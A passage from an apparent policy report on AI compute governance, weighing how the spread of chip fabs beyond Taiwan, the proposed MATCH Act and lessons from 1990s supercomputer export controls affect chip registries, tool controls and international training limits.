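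A registry would be easier to start at an integrated plant but harder to verify. It would need resident inspectors at the packaging line, a count of rejected dies, and keys issued by someone other than the owner. Congress could require all three while Terafab is still under construction. If it waits until the plant is running, the first chips will enter service with no count except the company's own.

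Reporting duties and training thresholds would barely change, because a developer has to count its operations no matter who made its chips. Checks by cloud providers would cover less, since an integrated firm does not rent computing power. A training licence would be simple to administer for a company that did everything in one country, but politically harder to refuse. An international limit would need less help from Taiwan, but its inspectors would have to enter plants that governments regard as strategic. China would be unlikely to accept a limit that left out Terafab, and the United States would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to a plant run by its main launch contractor.

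## Testing the levers against fabs in more countries

Governments in America, Europe and Asia are paying chipmakers to build fabs outside Taiwan. The effect on compute governance depends on which countries get the fabs and whose machines they use.

A fab in an allied country uses the same lithography machines and design software as a fab in Taiwan. Officials need one more government's help to inspect it, but toolmakers can still refuse to equip new fabs. They lose that power over a rival that fills its fabs with its own machines, as China is trying to do. Fabs in many smaller states would probably still need ASML's machines, but counting the world's chips would require permission from every one of those states.

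### Where the new fabs are

TSMC's largest foreign project is in Phoenix, Arizona. After five years of construction, its first fab there is increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to the company's profits (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In July 2026 the company announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, with at least four more 2-nanometre fabs (TechSpot, *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, 2026). The whole plan totals $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

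| Plant | Process | Progress or latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In production |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Machines due in late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm or better | Machines due in September 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December 2026, no production date |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | In production since late 2024 |
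| TSMC Dresden, Germany | 12 to 28 nm | Production planned for the end of 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Contract signed in 2025 to make Tesla's chips |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Mass production planned between October 2027 and March 2028 |

The second Arizona fab should start volume production 7 to 14 months after its machines arrive. If the third fab takes as long, it would start between April and November 2028 and would still need time to ramp up.

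The Kumamoto and Dresden plants do not bring the production of leading AI processors to more countries, because those chips need processes of about 5 nanometres or better. The plants do matter for the foundry due diligence rule, though, which covers logic chips made at 16 nanometres or below. Each plant adds a site where customers have to be checked, but TSMC still does the checking.

### What stays concentrated when the buildings move

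TSMC's chief executive said in April 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once its plan there was complete. The planned investment was $165 billion at the time. TSMC is still adding fabs in Taiwan (Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026)), so Arizona's eventual share is uncertain.

If TSMC kept its 90% share of leading-edge fabrication and did 30% of that work in Arizona, Taiwan would have 63% of the world total and Arizona 27%. The table gives the lowest possible Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each way of counting.

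| Counted by | All TSMC's leading fabs in Taiwan | 30% in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the fab | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Place where the fab stands | 8,100 | 4,700 |
| Company that makes the EUV machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Only the middle row changes, because inspectors need the consent of whoever governs the site to enter a fab. Rules enforced through TSMC's orders or ASML's deliveries are as strong as before. For now, ASML's delivery list also identifies every fab that uses EUV, so a new one in a friendly country would not be hard to find.

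Know-how is the part of chipmaking that spreads permanently, because every new fab trains several hundred engineers or more and no government can take back what they have learned.

With many small states, the difficulty is the number of consents. If ten states each had a fab, and each had an independent 95% chance of accepting inspectors, the chance that all ten would accept is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

For three states it is 86%. A chip registry can still work if one state refuses to join. If refusing states supplied 2% of new compute while the world's stock doubled every year from 40 million H100-equivalents, 12 million of the 600 million added over four years would be unregistered. That is a small share, but it is enough for more than 300 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a treaty that limited training would fail.

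### The toolmaking countries disagree

As long as every new leading fab needs Dutch, Japanese and American machines, those three governments together decide who can have one. Their rules differ most on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American companies such as Applied Materials may not maintain machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. Servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of an allied toolmaker's income. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the MATCH Act, complains that when Washington blocks an American sale, allied companies supply the customer instead.

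The text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in April, sets out how Washington would force the others to follow:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that the act covers. They repeat the review every year.
2. Within 150 days, they certify for each allied country either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
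3. Where diplomacy has failed, Commerce applies American controls to the ally's equipment. Any American content at all can bring a machine under the rules.
4. Commerce can lift those controls if the ally adopts its own, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened them.

The countrywide ban exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run.

Chinese fabs could buy machines while the deadlines ran. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, and China supplies about a fifth of its revenue. If a fifth of the machines also went to China, the full 240 days would let in

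130 × 0.2 × 240 ÷ 365 ≈ 17 machines.

That is enough for about 58,000 wafers a month on a 7-nanometre process, using the earlier round figure of 3,400 for each machine. Buyers who expected a ban would try to order more. Under the bill, officials who want the extension must report what they have done to prevent such stockpiling.

The bill also treats a Chinese tool as equal to the market leader's only if chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be indifferent between the two for high-volume production, or would prefer the Chinese one. SMIC could be running entirely on Chinese machines long before American law recognised them as equals, so an official who wants to know whether a chokepoint still exists should look at what SMIC uses.

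The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The package now has the leaders' backing, but the MATCH Act may be delayed until 2027 because Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and wants it amended first, as IO+ reports.

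The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, notes that this is a sharp change for a country that has mostly given in to American pressure.

Washington lost a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would go better because the United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and because this dispute concerns a few companies' sales, whereas Europeans saw the pipeline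 as vital to their energy supply.

That may be right about sales, but servicing is less certain. Some experts think all of China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without ASML and Tokyo Electron, a view ChinaTalk reports but does not share. Both companies hire their field engineers in China, and those engineers could keep repairing the machines for a new employer. Parts are harder to replace. ASML's DUV machines regularly need new lasers, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop the laser makers from supplying them, or how well a Chinese firm such as Beijing RSLaser could take over.

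Coercion has another limit, which matters more as fabs spread. Threatening ASML will not make Dutch customs officers search shipments or German officials admit inspectors to a fab in Dresden, so Washington needs governments that want to help.

### How supercomputer controls lost their hold

The United States has tried before to control computers that other countries could also make. Until the mid-1980s it controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Then personal computers became too small, too numerous and too widely manufactured to control, and the Commerce Department began lifting the restrictions on them in January 1985.

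Supercomputers looked easier to control because only a few companies made them. When Japan became a serious competitor, Washington and Tokyo agreed in 1984 to control exports jointly. From 1991 each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the source for this history, is a Stanford study that the US Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. It judges that controls on computers worked during the Cold War, with few known cases of hostile countries secretly obtaining Western supercomputers.

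The study gives three conditions for such a policy to make sense:

1. Some important military problems cannot be solved well without high-performance computers.
2. Hostile countries have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible. Hostile countries must also have no source of them outside the group of states that controls exports.

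The third condition still holds if a new maker is in a cooperating state, as the accord with Japan showed. Goodman and colleagues also describe the strain on the accord around 1990, when several European companies that it did not bind seemed ready to enter the market.

Controls applied above a performance threshold, which officials measured from 1991 in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They kept raising it.

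| Year | Level at which controls on supercomputers began |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million floating-point operations a second (roughly 100 MTOPS) |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | For China and Russia, 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 2002 | For China and Russia, 190,000 MTOPS |

The civilian limit of 1996 was 36 times the limit of 1991. The limit of 2002 was almost a thousand times as high.

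Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over these figures with a method. The lower bound for a threshold is the performance of machines that governments cannot realistically control. It depends on how many units makers sell, how small the units are, how many resellers handle them and how easily an owner can add processors. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding important military use that still requires a better machine. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, no threshold works.

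In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses started at about 7,000 and another at 10,000, so there was still room for a threshold. But the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would leave no room below the first group, and to pass 16,000 before 2000. With steady growth, it would pass 10,000, where the second group started, in about 1998.

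Clustering, which means linking ordinary computers so that they work on one problem, made this worse. From 1996 a civilian buyer in China could import a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. If a quarter of the performance were lost in communication, two of them would give

2 × 7,000 × 0.75 = 10,500 MTOPS,

which is above the level of the second group of military uses. Neither sale would have needed permission.

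*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for calling these machines uncontrollable. For example, the study's claim that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand is too vague to test. Agencies gave the auditors no evidence that any hostile country had secretly upgraded an American machine. American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls, so GAO thought that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere.

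Officials had relaxed the rules on computer exports. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, and sellers took over much of the work of screening buyers. Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. American officials could visit a machine after delivery to check where it was, but they could not tell how its owner used it, and China did not always allow the visits.

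The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2006 report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson, reported that most new desktop computers managed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. Many ordinary desktops therefore exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. Goodman and colleagues were right that controls were weakening, but GAO had good reason to say that officials gave up control in 1996 without evidence that they had to.

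### The same two bounds for AI chips

Controls on AI chips work better than the Stanford criteria suggest. By those criteria, single chips look hard to control because NVIDIA will make 5.9 million this year, each is small, and many resellers handle them. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips together, along with the power to run them, whereas a weapons designer in the 1990s could manage with one or two computers. Governments that want to control AI training should therefore apply their rules to quantities of chips, as the American limit of 760 H100s per data centre now does.

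Two bounds apply here as well. For a secret training run, the lower bound is the largest cluster that a government might fail to find, perhaps 1,000 H100s. The upper bound is the cluster needed to train a model with the dangerous capability, which is 37,000 H100s if training takes 10²⁶ operations today. Better algorithms lower this upper bound, but the upper bounds for the military uses in the Stanford study did not fall in this way. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, the two bounds meet in about two years.

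If the size of cluster that escapes notice also doubled each year, because more fabs and more owners made searches harder, they would meet after

ln 37 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.5 years.

The geographic spread of fabs would in that case bring the date forward by about six months.

Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating their bounds at least every 12 months, because governments had tended to put off reviews until industry complained loudly enough. This advice applies more strongly to AI thresholds.

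### Whether to keep chipmaking concentrated

Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, partly through export controls on tools. Barnett also worries that more countries developing AI would make any agreement harder, especially if they were not clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing.

Governments that subsidise fabs see the same concentration as a danger. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and a blockade or an earthquake could stop most of the world's production of leading chips. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and Japan is subsidising the chipmaker Rapidus.

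If Taiwan had 90% of leading-edge fabrication and lost all of it, 10% would remain. If 27 percentage points of Taiwan's share were in Arizona instead, 37% would remain, almost four times as much. Arizona's wafers would also need packaging outside Taiwan, so subsidies for fabs without packaging plants would reduce the risk much less than this suggests.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of the supply chain. Fabs can be spread across several places for resilience without losing control, provided that there are few toolmakers and that fabs are built only where governments cooperate. Barnett's minimum demand is that chipmaking tools go only to countries likely to accept future verification, which does not rule out fabs in Arizona or Dresden. Concentration in Taiwan also puts governance at risk, because a war there could destroy the main place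 where anyone could count AI chips and end the contact between Washington and Beijing that an international limit needs.

Spreading fabs among cooperating states is therefore the better policy, but it has two weaknesses. It leaves the dependence on ASML in place, which is as much a single point of failure as TSMC, and a state that cooperates today may stop. Officials could decide who gets leading fabs using a system like the 1996 computer rules, which sorted countries into four groups partly by their membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of their own export controls and their past record with licences. But a lithography machine can work for 20 years, and Washington changed its treatment of both the United Arab Emirates and Singapore within a few months of 2026.

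Subsidies offer a partial remedy. Before paying for a fab, when its bargaining power is greatest, a government can require the owner to accept inspectors, register every chip, and return machines or shut them down if the rules change. The host government would also have to agree to these terms, since a later government there could otherwise forbid the company to comply.

### Verdicts for geographic spread

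Controls on chip sales would stay almost as effective if fabs spread among allies, because the foreign direct product rule would still apply. A rival with its own supply chain would make the controls ineffective once its chips were good and plentiful enough. American law would still formally cover fabs in small states, but BIS would depend on local authorities to enforce it, as it already does with resellers in Malaysia.

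Tool controls become more important as fabs spread, because they determine where the next fab can open. The number of fabs hardly affects these controls, but disagreement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan weakens them. A Chinese lithography machine good enough to export would also weaken them, since small states could then equip fabs without permission from any of the three. More fabs also mean more places from which parts and trained engineers could leak. The first sign of a leak might be a machine delivered to one country and found working in another.

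A chip registry could still work with a dozen more plants in allied countries if each host country joined before its plant opened. The 1984 accord with Japan is an encouraging model, because it brought in the second supplier country while there were still only two. Location checks and meters depend on the companies that design the chips, so moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona would not affect them. A Chinese designer would affect them, and so would a fab in a small state that made chips without these features.

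New fabs would barely affect reporting duties and training thresholds, but an international limit would need the agreement of every state with a leading fab. Today Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China have nearly all of these fabs. Japan will join them if Rapidus succeeds, and would probably not be difficult to persuade. If ten more states with differing loyalties had leading fabs, they would be difficult to persuade, and any one of them could supply the few hundred wafers needed for a secret training run.
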